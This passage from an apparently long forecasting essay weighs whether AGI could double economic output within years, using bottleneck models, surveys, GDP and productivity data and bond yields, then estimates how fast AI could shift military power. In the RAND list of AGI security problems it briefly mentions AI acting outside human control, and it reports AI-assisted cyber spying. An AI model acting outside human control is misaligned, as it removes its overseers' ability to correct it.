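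The formula also gives the strongest argument for a late and sudden rise in growth. Suppose AI takes over another 5% of today's economy each year, with unlimited productivity, and *σ* is 0.5. Output grows by 5% in the first year, 10% in the tenth, 33% in the seventeenth and 100% in the nineteenth. Growth speeds up because the work AI has not yet taken over limits output, and each year's 5% is a larger share of that remaining work. At *σ* = 0.3, growth would not pass 30% until the nineteenth year.

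Steady automation could therefore produce an abrupt economic change. This example would still count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, because output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. Growth could also stop just as suddenly if people had to keep doing the last 5% of tasks. Output would then level off at 20 times its starting level, or at 3.6 times if *σ* were 0.3.

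In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also concludes that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. He adds that harm may come before the gains, because an attacker has to break only one link.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti built a model to estimate the timing of this process. In the model, automation helps people find new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. They based it on American data since 1950 and ran two versions.

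In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, in which machines' productivity has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration.

In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always require people, incomes become infinite before 2060, which means the model has broken down. Even in this scenario, growth at the end of the 2036 to 2041 window is only about half the 19% a year needed for the economy to double in four years. The scenario also starts with 4.2% growth in 2020,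 about double the actual rate, so it is more a hypothetical than a projection.

The historical measurements behind both versions are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks were automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They also mark the draft as preliminary.

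A bigger problem for forecasting AGI is that the model automates tasks one after another, as machines become cheaper than people at each. A system that matched skilled people at almost all cognitive work could remove thousands of bottlenecks within a few years. Bayesian Investor makes a similar objection in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that the two camps disagree so strongly largely because economists regard bottlenecks as serious constraints.

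Earlier automation would help, but the table suggests that automating cognitive work alone would not produce explosive growth. Automating 90% or 99% of the economy requires machines that can also build and repair things, carry goods and care for people.

### When machines build machines

If machines could do every task, the supply of human workers would no longer limit output. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that physical equipment such as chips and robots would limit it instead, because software can be copied almost instantly. Output would then grow about as fast as the stock of equipment, and the equipment's owners would receive nearly all income.

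A simple equation shows how fast the stock could grow:

growth rate = (share of output invested ÷ value of capital per unit of yearly output) − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti's figures for the United States are investment of 20% of output, capital worth 2.5 years of output, and depreciation of 5% a year. These imply growth of 20% ÷ 2.5 − 5% = 3% a year. Full automation would therefore not cause a boom by itself if output per machine and the share of output invested stayed the same.

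But machines would probably produce more if they were never idle for lack of workers. If labour earns 60% of output and *σ* is 0.5, the bottleneck formula implies that unlimited labour would multiply the same equipment's output by 2.5. Capital would then be worth one year of output instead of 2.5 years. At *σ* = 0.3, it would be worth 1.7 years.

| Share of output invested | Equipment as productive as today | Unlimited labour, *σ* = 0.3 | Unlimited labour, *σ* = 0.5 |
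|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% a year | 7% a year | 15% a year |
| 35% | 9% | 16% | 30% |
| 50% | 15% | 25% | 45% |

These are rough figures for illustration. They treat the labour of AI and robots as free, but some of the investment would have to pay for chips and robots, which would slow growth. Better designs would speed growth up, since each new generation of machines would produce more for the same cost. The table still shows that explosive growth needs a large rise in investment as well as full automation, unless the machines improve quickly.

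Researchers at Forethought describe such an industrial expansion in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which raises output without any new kind of machine. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, much smaller and faster machines take over manufacturing. The first stage matters for a forecast because it could begin soon after AGI, while robots are still scarce. But it could not last long, because the number of human workers grows slowly.

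The research group Epoch AI combines many of these mechanisms in *GATE* (2025), a model that anyone can run online with their own assumptions. It links AI development to the economy in a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software, which together increase effective compute.
2. Training computation determines what share of tasks AI can do, and running computation determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
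3. Digital workers, people and other capital produce output, part of which pays for more investment.

Users of *GATE* can change how easily AI and human work substitute for each other, how much effective compute full automation requires, and how costly it is to expand production quickly. They can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. In the model, displaced workers either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce. *GATE* gives a growth path for each set of assumptions, not a single forecast. Jones and Tonetti list it among the studies that find explosive growth possible.

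Some of *GATE*'s simplifications make growth too fast. The model assumes a planner who makes all investment decisions, aims to maximise long-run consumption and, in the standard version, knows in advance how AI will develop. This planner would spend heavily on AI long before real investors felt safe doing so. Epoch AI offers an optional setting that adds uncertainty, which it expects to moderate investment. *GATE* also ignores shortages of training data and does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so it cannot show a long delay before robots can do manual work. It also leaves out productivity growth from research unrelated to AI, but this omission makes growth slower.

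*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other studies in which full or nearly full automation could also lead to fast growth. In Anton Korinek's model of an economy after AGI, productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who take the idea of explosive growth seriously, put its chance by 2100 at only about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. That date is almost sixty years after 2041.

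### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey on this question for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

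Participants forecast American economic growth first without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, and then assuming it would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can work in any home or factory. This scenario is a higher bar than AGI, and economists gave it a 14% chance on average.

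| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, all things considered | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% a year | 3.5% a year | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

All figures are medians. Economists forecast 3.3% for 2025 to 2029 under rapid progress, but most of those years come before AI reaches the level described, so the later period is a better test.

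No group's median forecast is close to 19% a year, and neither are the typical 90th percentiles. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the economists' reasons are that past technologies took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, populations are ageing, and no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The respondents who expected the most growth usually expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

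In their survey, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. O'Neill and colleagues instead think published forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. The survey is better evidence on this point because Karger and colleagues asked people to assume the same AI progress.

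These results deserve some weight, but less than the survey's careful design might suggest. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those invited. Only two came from the group of well-known economists. Participants gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so their answers don't show how likely they thought 19% growth was. They also all answered before METR published its evidence of faster AI research in November 2026.

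Later surveys have found similar caution. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that the institute surveyed the same kinds of people in spring 2026, and about 80% of each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like it did in 2026. The *Financial Times* surveyed 94 economists for an October article, and 54% expected AI to bring significant growth in many or almost all of the G20 economies within ten years, according to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu. "Significant" could mean half a percentage point a year, so this result is weak evidence about abrupt change.

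EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether, by the end of 2033, American output per person will rise within a single year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, so the person betting on the boom breaks even if the boom has a 20% chance. That is much higher than the survey medians would suggest, but it reflects the views of very few people.

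### Energy, rules, experiments and human service

Energy is the most concrete obstacle to very fast growth. Suppose the energy supply were fixed, energy accounted for 5% of output and every other input became unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs (*σ*) were 0.5, output could still rise twentyfold before energy stopped it, which would take 11 years at 30% growth. At *σ* = 0.3, output could rise 3.6 times, in about five years. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*, a review by Andersson Lipcsey (2023), reports a similar conclusion from Philip Trammell and Korinek, that explosive growth might continue for a while, until production runs into limits such as energy or land. A fixed energy supply would therefore be a stronger argument against decades of explosive growth than against a single four-year doubling of output.

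Build times are a more serious problem for the doubling. In the earlier table, investing 35% of output gives 30% growth if new equipment starts work a year after people pay for it. If power stations and factories took three years longer, growth would fall to 17%, because each round of expansion would have to wait for the last. With five extra years, it would fall below 14%. Either delay would put growth below the 19% threshold. Robots working around the clock could shorten build times, but people would first have to build the robots at the present speed.

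Regulation could slow the construction of data centres and the use of AI. The chief economists consulted for the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) expect local opposition to new data centres, along with higher utility bills. If rules kept AI out of industries that produce 30% of output, unlimited productivity everywhere else could multiply total output by at most 3.3 at *σ* = 0.5, and by at most 1.7 at *σ* = 0.3. In the second case, output could not double unless workers and equipment moved into the protected industries.

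People who expect fast growth often reply that competition would push governments to relax their rules. Some could well do so, but one permissive country would have trouble doubling world output alone. If it started with a quarter of world output and nobody else grew, its economy would have to become five times as large. To do that in four years, it would have to grow by about 50% a year.

Slow physical experiments could delay economic growth as well as AGI, especially in medicine, materials and engineering. AI could run more experiments at once, choose them better and replace some with simulations, but nobody has shown how much time this would save across the economy. Slow experiments would limit growth most before capable robots exist, because developing those robots will take many physical tests. They would matter less afterward, because an economy can grow very fast by making more copies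 of machines it already knows how to build.

Many people may also still want a human nurse, teacher or athlete. Jones and Tonetti give as examples helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom. If everything else became cheap, people would spend most of their money on such services, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at providing them. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

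But that rate applies at the end of the process, and output could multiply several times before then. The preference may also weaken as the price difference grows. Someone who would pay twice as much for a human tutor might not pay a hundred times as much.

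## Checking economic and market data for an early sign

American economic growth rose from an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 to 4.3% in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA's first official estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, which it raised on 25 November.

An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Wolfers (2026) explains in *Unpacking a Datapalooza* that a rate of 3.4% means output rose about 0.8% in the quarter itself, and at 4.3% it rose about 1.1%. Over the four quarters to September, output grew by only about 2.3%, because it had barely grown at the end of 2025. To double in four years, output would have to grow 19% a year, so any early sign of a doubling would have to be in the details of these figures or in financial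 markets.

### Telling a building boom from a productivity jump

AI can raise output because companies build data centres, or because people who use AI produce more per hour of work. Productivity gains last after construction ends, but construction adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising. For example, if AI investment rises from 3% to 4% of GDP in one year, it adds about a percentage point to growth. If companies spend the same amount the next year, it adds nothing, and if they cut back to the old level, it subtracts about a point.

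Business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment rose at 37.4%, according to first estimates reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Home building fell at a rate of 3.3%. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that some AI building is replacing other building. He notes that spending on structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that firms in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers.

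Imports reduce the effect further. Statisticians add up GDP as

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

If an American company spends $1 billion on AI servers and $900 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $900 million. GDP therefore rises by $100 million, the value of American transport, installation and sales margins. The GDP calculation subtracts imports to remove the foreign output that the investment figure includes, not because imports reduce American output.

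Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that, on the revised figures, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. That comparison leaves out data centre buildings and power stations, which American workers build. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, includes them and finds that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though the amount varied widely from quarter to quarter.

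AI may also have raised growth indirectly. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8% rate, while Baker calculates that total wages rose only 0.6% after inflation over the previous year. He thinks richer households were spending their stock market gains, which would make some of the growth depend on AI share prices. Goods that firms had produced but not yet sold also added to growth. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) identifies these goods as the main change from the second quarter in the first estimate. Chinn (2026) reports in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* that forecasts from late November put fourth-quarter growth at 2.9%.

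| Measure | In a building boom | In a productivity jump | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in computers | Rises fast | Rises or levels off | Up at a 37.4% annual rate |
| Price of computing equipment | Rises with demand | Falls as production gets cheaper | Up at a 13.1% annual rate |
| Hours worked | Rise | Flat or falling for the same output | Unchanged in the third quarter |
| Output per hour | Little change | Rises for years | Up 2.4% over the year |

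The first two rows fit a building boom. Hours worked fit a productivity jump better.

### Productivity, jobs and adoption

The Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The preliminary estimate was 3.6%, and Baker had expected slightly over 2%. But a single quarter is weak evidence, because when demand rises suddenly, firms often get more out of their existing staff before hiring, which temporarily raises measured productivity.

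Productivity grew 2.4% over a full year, only slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth has risen from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.3% since then. Most of that improvement came too early for generative AI to explain it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff paper 2026-074.

The BLS release shows a more striking rise at nonfinancial corporations, where productivity grew 5.0% over the year and profit per unit of output grew 18.7%. These companies make up a large part of the business sector, so the rest of it must have done badly for the sector's productivity to rise only 2.4%. The gap could come from how statisticians divide output between the two groups. If the 5.0% growth rate continued for another year or two and remained after revisions, it would be much better evidence of a productivity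 jump than the 4.9%.

Carollo and colleagues compile figures on data centre investment, prices, AI companies' revenue and AI use, along with published research on jobs and productivity. They conclude that AI's effects on total productivity and the labour market look small so far, with some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They expect large and lasting productivity gains later. The paper is good evidence that AI had not transformed the economy by the spring, but they finished most of the analysis in June 2026, before the third-quarter figures and the autumn's new models.

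Comparing industries isolates AI's effect better than looking at economy-wide figures. If AI were speeding up growth, industries with much work that AI can do, such as finance and information, should increasingly outpace industries such as construction. In July, Soto and colleagues found higher productivity growth in the industries more exposed to AI, but the gap had not clearly widened. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% in the year to September, which also suggests that any gain is not yet widespread, although manufacturing productivity growth was almost as weak long before generative AI.

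Slow growth in the labour force also makes it hard to tell from job figures whether AI is replacing workers. Total hours worked rose only 0.2% over that year, but in February, Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, said that the labour force had hardly grown over the previous year either. With few new people looking for work, an economy can create almost no jobs and still have a normal unemployment rate. Early evidence that Soto and colleagues cite suggests that AI affects young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs, so the hiring of young people in exposed occupations is a more useful series than total employment.

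Firms' shallow use of AI could explain why so little shows up in the economic data. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The figures differ partly because large firms, which each employ far more people, are more likely to use AI. Adoption among firms rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. A survey of executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use was wide but shallow, and that measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives thought they were getting.

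### What AI companies' revenue can show

Revenue has an advantage over adoption surveys, because a customer who pays a large bill every month probably uses AI for more than occasional small tasks. Carollo and colleagues report that by mid-2026, the companies that make AI models accounted for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output.

Very fast revenue growth must soon either slow or show up in national statistics. Suppose AI companies earn $50 billion a year, less than 0.2% of output in an economy of about $30 trillion. If their revenue grew tenfold a year, it would reach $5 trillion after two years, or a sixth of today's output. At sixfold growth it would reach $1.8 trillion, or 6%. A forecaster who watches revenue could therefore see a large economic effect coming a year or two before it dominated the growth figures.

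But adding up the sales of AI companies counts some output more than once. If a customer pays a developer $1, the developer pays 60 cents of it to a cloud company, and the cloud company pays 30 cents to a chipmaker, total sales are $1.90, even though the customer bought something worth $1. Revenue also reflects what customers expect to gain rather than what they do gain, and a company that covers its expenses with investors' money can keep buying AI for years without profiting from it. Sales to ordinary firms that keep renewing their contracts are better evidence than sales to other AI companies.

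### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus used a set of tests chosen in advance to check whether the economy is nearing a singularity. He defines this as a point after which growth rises sharply because information technology keeps improving at an accelerating pace. He modeled an economy approaching that point and worked out what should happen to six measures.

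| Measure | As a singularity approaches | Nordhaus's result | Where it stands now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Failed: growth was slowing | Faster than in 2007–2019, close to the long-run average |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Passed, but slowly | Labour's share is 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 |
| Price of capital goods | Falls faster and faster | Failed: slow fall outside computers | Computer prices are rising |
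| Capital compared with output | Rises | Failed: slight fall | Unclear: more data centres, fewer other structures |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises towards 100% | Passed, but slowly | Probably still rising |
| Wages | Growth speeds up | Failed: growth was slowing | Real hourly pay up 0.7% over the year |

Four of the six predictions failed when Nordhaus ran the tests, as *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, also reports. By this rough reading, three now pass, two fail and one is unclear. This is more favourable to the forecast, but each pass has an ordinary explanation. Productivity picked up before generative AI spread, labour's share was falling long before that, and the data centre boom would raise information technology's share of capital even if the data centres never proved useful. The rise in computer prices is equally weak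 evidence against the forecast, since it probably reflects a temporary chip shortage.

The speed of the change matters as well as its direction. Nordhaus concluded that growth of 20% a year was a century or more away, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). His model shows why. In the simulation that Overcoming Bias describes, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, so machines can replace people fairly easily. The ratio of capital's income to labour's then changes in proportion to

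(effective capital ÷ labour)^(1 − 1 ÷ elasticity)

At an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent is 0.2. If effective capital grows 10% a year and labour stays constant, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises by about 1.9% a year, and capital's share takes more than 130 years to rise from 40% to 90%. In practice it would rise somewhat faster, because a richer economy invests more.

An elasticity of 5 would cut the 130 years to 34. Nordhaus measured an economy in which computers mostly helped people do their jobs. AGI could do almost all the cognitive work itself, which would raise the elasticity, and the old data series might not show the rise in advance. His tests are therefore good evidence that computers as people used them were not leading to a singularity, but much weaker evidence about AGI.

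The wage test is also open to dispute, because wages grow faster and faster in Nordhaus's model but collapse in Korinek's model of an economy after AGI. Slow wage growth therefore counts against explosive growth by Nordhaus's route but is consistent with Korinek's.

### What interest rates should do

Financial markets could react years before output does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people have less reason to save if they expect to become far richer or to die soon. If many people saved less and borrowed more, loans would become more expensive, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise before either outcome.

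The standard formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, is

real interest rate = time preference + *γ* × growth of consumption per person

Time preference is the extra return people want merely for waiting. The number *γ* measures their aversion to uneven consumption, or how much less they value an extra dollar when they are richer. Estimates range from about 0.5 to 5. With a time preference of 1%, the formula gives these rates:

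| Growth per year | *γ* = 0.5 | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 4% | 7% |
| 19% | 10.5% | 20% | 39% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

A yearly risk of extinction works like a higher time preference, so a 1% risk adds about one point to the rate.

Chow and colleagues support the formula with data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of forecasters in 89 countries show a similar link between rates and expected growth. This is useful evidence for ordinary growth, but applying the formula to growth of 19% or 30% means extrapolating far beyond the data.

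In their first post on the subject, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. However, investors could think transformative AI fairly likely without pushing rates very high.

Suppose growth is 2% a year for ten years. After that it either stays at 2% or jumps to 19% for the next twenty. With *γ* at 1 and time preference at 1%, a promise of one dollar in thirty years is worth about 41 cents today if growth stays ordinary and 1.4 cents if it jumps. Investors who are unsure will pay an average of the two, weighted by the odds, and the price determines the interest rate:

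| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 28% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 9.8% |
| 100% | 14.3% |

A 10% chance of a boom adds only a third of a percentage point to interest rates, which would be very hard to separate from everything else that moves them. The effect is small because bonds are most valuable to their owners if no one gets rich, so their price depends largely on that outcome. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't see a boom as nearly certain, but weak evidence that they dismiss the possibility.

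The rate might also not rise for other reasons. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that new products could keep extra money valuable to people who are already rich. Someone with a comfortable income today might save more if they expected to be able to buy another fifty healthy years in 2045. People who care mainly about being richer than their neighbours would have no reason to save less if everyone got rich together. Both exceptions apply only to the good outcome, so a rising risk of extinction should still raise rates.

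### Bond yields around AI releases and in 2026

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compared yields on American government bonds before and after 15 AI releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect a boom.

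Under their model, an average release either lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of extremely fast growth or extinction by about 0.13 percentage points, or lowered expected growth, or did some of both. Bonds can't be used to tell a very good outcome from a very bad one, because an investor has no use for the money in either case. The releases may also have been impressive, but less so than investors had hoped.

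With so few releases, there is a serious risk that the result is a coincidence. Three of them came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, when yields were falling sharply as inflation eased. Andrews and Farboodi used statistical tests to allow for other news, but the tests assume that the release dates were effectively random. The study is modest evidence that investors did not become more confident during 2023 and 2024 that a boom was coming. It includes none of the models that impressed people in 2026.

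Since then, the yield on ten-year American government bonds has risen, by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Baker describes AI spending as the generally accepted explanation but is not sure he agrees. He suggests that investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep its short-term rate higher. Inflation is another possible explanation, because ordinary bond yields include compensation for expected inflation. Consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The war with Iran has also increased military spending, which the government may have to fund by borrowing.

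Even if AI caused the rise in interest rates, that would not necessarily mean investors expect explosive growth, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push up rates whether or not the data centres turn out to be useful. Most of the rise in mortgage rates came in the last two months of the 12-month period, before METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November, so that study cannot explain it.

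A ten-year bond bought in October 2026 matures in 2036, before most of the period the forecast covers. A better measure is the rate investors expect between 2036 and 2046, which is roughly double the 20-year rate, minus the 10-year rate. If inflation-linked bonds paid 2.5% over 10 years and 3% over 20, the implied rate for the second decade would be 3.5%. A rise in this rate, with little change in short-term rates, would be hard to attribute to the Federal Reserve's plans or the current building boom. It would not be proof, though, since investors might be worried about government debt instead.

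Share prices are even harder to interpret, because a rising stock market is compatible with almost any forecast about AGI. Faster growth should raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices. AI companies could also become very profitable by selling systems that do the same work for slightly less than workers cost, which would add little to total output.

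### Which series would move first

Like Sarma and colleagues, Soto and colleagues expect capabilities to come first, then wide use, then measurable effects. The following order adds investment and market prices, though some steps could overlap if AI spread unusually fast.

| Series | When it would probably move | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Years before growth rises, if investors expect it | Government debt, central bank policy |
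| AI revenue and data centre spending | As companies prepare for demand | Over-optimism, sales between AI companies |
| Use of AI by ordinary firms | Months to years after capable models appear | Changes in survey questions |
| Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs | Soon after firms start relying on AI | A general slowdown |
| Productivity gap between exposed and other industries | After firms reorganise their work | Different trends before AI |
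| Total productivity and GDP | Often years after investment | Inventories, revisions, the business cycle |

Official statistics could miss the beginning of a productivity jump, partly because output in services is hard to measure. Suppose a law firm used to write 100 contracts a month at $1,000 each. With AI it writes 300 at $200 each. Its output has tripled, but its revenue has fallen from $100,000 to $60,000. If statisticians miss the drop in price, they will record a 40% fall in output.

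Productivity statistics may also show the gain in the wrong industry, because most firms use AI to make other products. They also mostly don't count the time staff spend reorganising work as output, which is one cause of the productivity J-curve. Research results can take even longer to appear in the statistics. Carollo and colleagues cite the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, as an example of AI speeding up research, but such a proof adds nothing to GDP until somebody sells a product that depends on it.

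Normal year-to-year variation hides small changes in growth even when the measurements are right. Suppose productivity growth in a typical year is about one percentage point above or below its trend. A change in the trend is clearly visible when it is at least twice the uncertainty in the average, which takes about 4 ÷ *d*² years for a change of *d* points. It would therefore take 16 years to establish a lasting rise of half a point, four years for a rise of one point, and one year for a rise of two points. A gradual gain from AI could go unrecognised until the 2040s, while growth of 19% would be obvious within a quarter or two of its start.

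## Estimating how fast military power could shift

National accounts value a weapon at its cost, regardless of its usefulness in war, so growth figures may not reflect a large change in military power. A forecaster instead has to estimate how long armed forces would take to put a new AI capability to use, and whether a rival could respond in time.

### RAND's five problems

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists the ways AGI could threaten national security. Jim Mitre gave this testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, a RAND colleague. AGI might:

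1. give one state a sudden, decisive "wonder weapon"
2. shift the balance of power by changing how states compete
3. help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction
4. act on its own, outside human control
5. make war more likely as states race to get it first

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is AI that finds so many flaws in a rival's computer defences that the rival cannot strike back in cyberspace. A government could secretly run such a system from a few data centres soon after a company developed it.

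A systemic shift would come from whole armed forces adopting AGI. It could change whether hiding or searching is more effective, or whether it is better to buy a few precise weapons or many cheap ones. The shift would probably take years, and rivals would see much of it happening.

Either could make the military claim true, though a systemic shift would have to happen quickly to count as abrupt. The other three problems could do terrible harm without putting any state ahead. A terrorist's engineered virus, for example, would threaten the leading country as much as its rivals.

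The political scientist James Fearon covers the same list in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks wonder weapons and systemic shifts are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race, mainly because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. He worries more about terrorism and propaganda.

### A procedure for timing the change

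To estimate how quickly AI could produce a military advantage, a forecaster can work through four steps:

1. Name the route, such as cyber operations, and the rival it would work against.
2. List everything that has to happen between the AI capability and a force that can use it.
3. Put a time on each item. Add up the ones that must follow one another, and count only the longest of any that can run side by side.
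4. Find the slowest item, since speeding up the others will save little time.

The total then has to be compared with the rival's response:

usable window = time until the rival notices + time the rival needs to respond − time to field the capability

The first and last times are measured from the date the leader gets the AI capability. If the result is negative, the rival will have a countermeasure before the leader has a weapon.

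GAO, the US government's audit office, found in July 2026 that major American weapon programmes now take an average of more than 12 years to deliver a capability. The table splits 12 years between design, testing and production, and adds two years for training and doctrine (the rules for how forces fight). The split and the cyber figures are illustrative.

| Step | Cyber advantage | New weapon today | Design 10 times faster | Everything else also 2 times faster |
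|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 2 weeks | 5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Testing | 1 week | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Factories and production | None | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Training, doctrine and approval | 3 weeks | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 weeks | 14 years | 9.5 years | 5 years |

Making design ten times faster cuts the total time by only about a third, because testing and production then take up most of it. If AGI sped up only design, the weapon would miss the seven-year deadline for the military claim.

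Suppose the rival notices the 9.5-year programme after two years, when testing is under way, and needs five years to respond. It will be ready two and a half years before the weapon is. If the programme takes five years and the rival notices after one, but still needs five to respond, the leader gets a window of one year. In the cyber case, a rival that notices only when the attack begins and needs four weeks to recover gives the leader a window of four weeks. Even a window that short could matter a great deal if a war started during it.

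A frightened government could build weapons faster than peacetime procurement suggests. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years from 1942. However, political will does not always speed up development. GAO reports that the Pentagon's rapid acquisition pathway is meant to take five years, but that some programmes entered it with technologies that needed longer.

Applied to four routes, the procedure gives roughly these times once capable AI exists. They are judgements, not measurements.

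| Route | Time to first serious use | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Weeks to months | Getting access and approval |
| Intelligence and planning | Months to two years | Collecting data, and commanders' trust |
| Large numbers of autonomous systems | Two to five years | Components, factories and reorganisation |
| Weapons based on new research | Five to fourteen years | Testing and production |

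### Cyber operations

AI already speeds up the early steps of this route. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign that targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. In June 2026, AI Frontiers cited Anthropic's Mythos as showing that AI can find software flaws, which an attacker might use to confuse or delay a nuclear power's warning systems. These cases are good evidence that AI helps attackers, but breaking into a few organisations is far easier than disabling a major power's forces on a chosen day.

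How long an attacker's advantage lasts depends partly on how quickly the defender's bureaucracy acts. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that bureaucracy can limit how quickly defenders adopt new technology. If an attacker knows of 1,000 software flaws and the defender fixes half of the remaining flaws each month, about 16 will be left after six months. If slow approvals limit the defender to a tenth each month, about 531 will be left. Governments can shorten the delay by approving software upgrades in advance and letting junior officials make tactical decisions.

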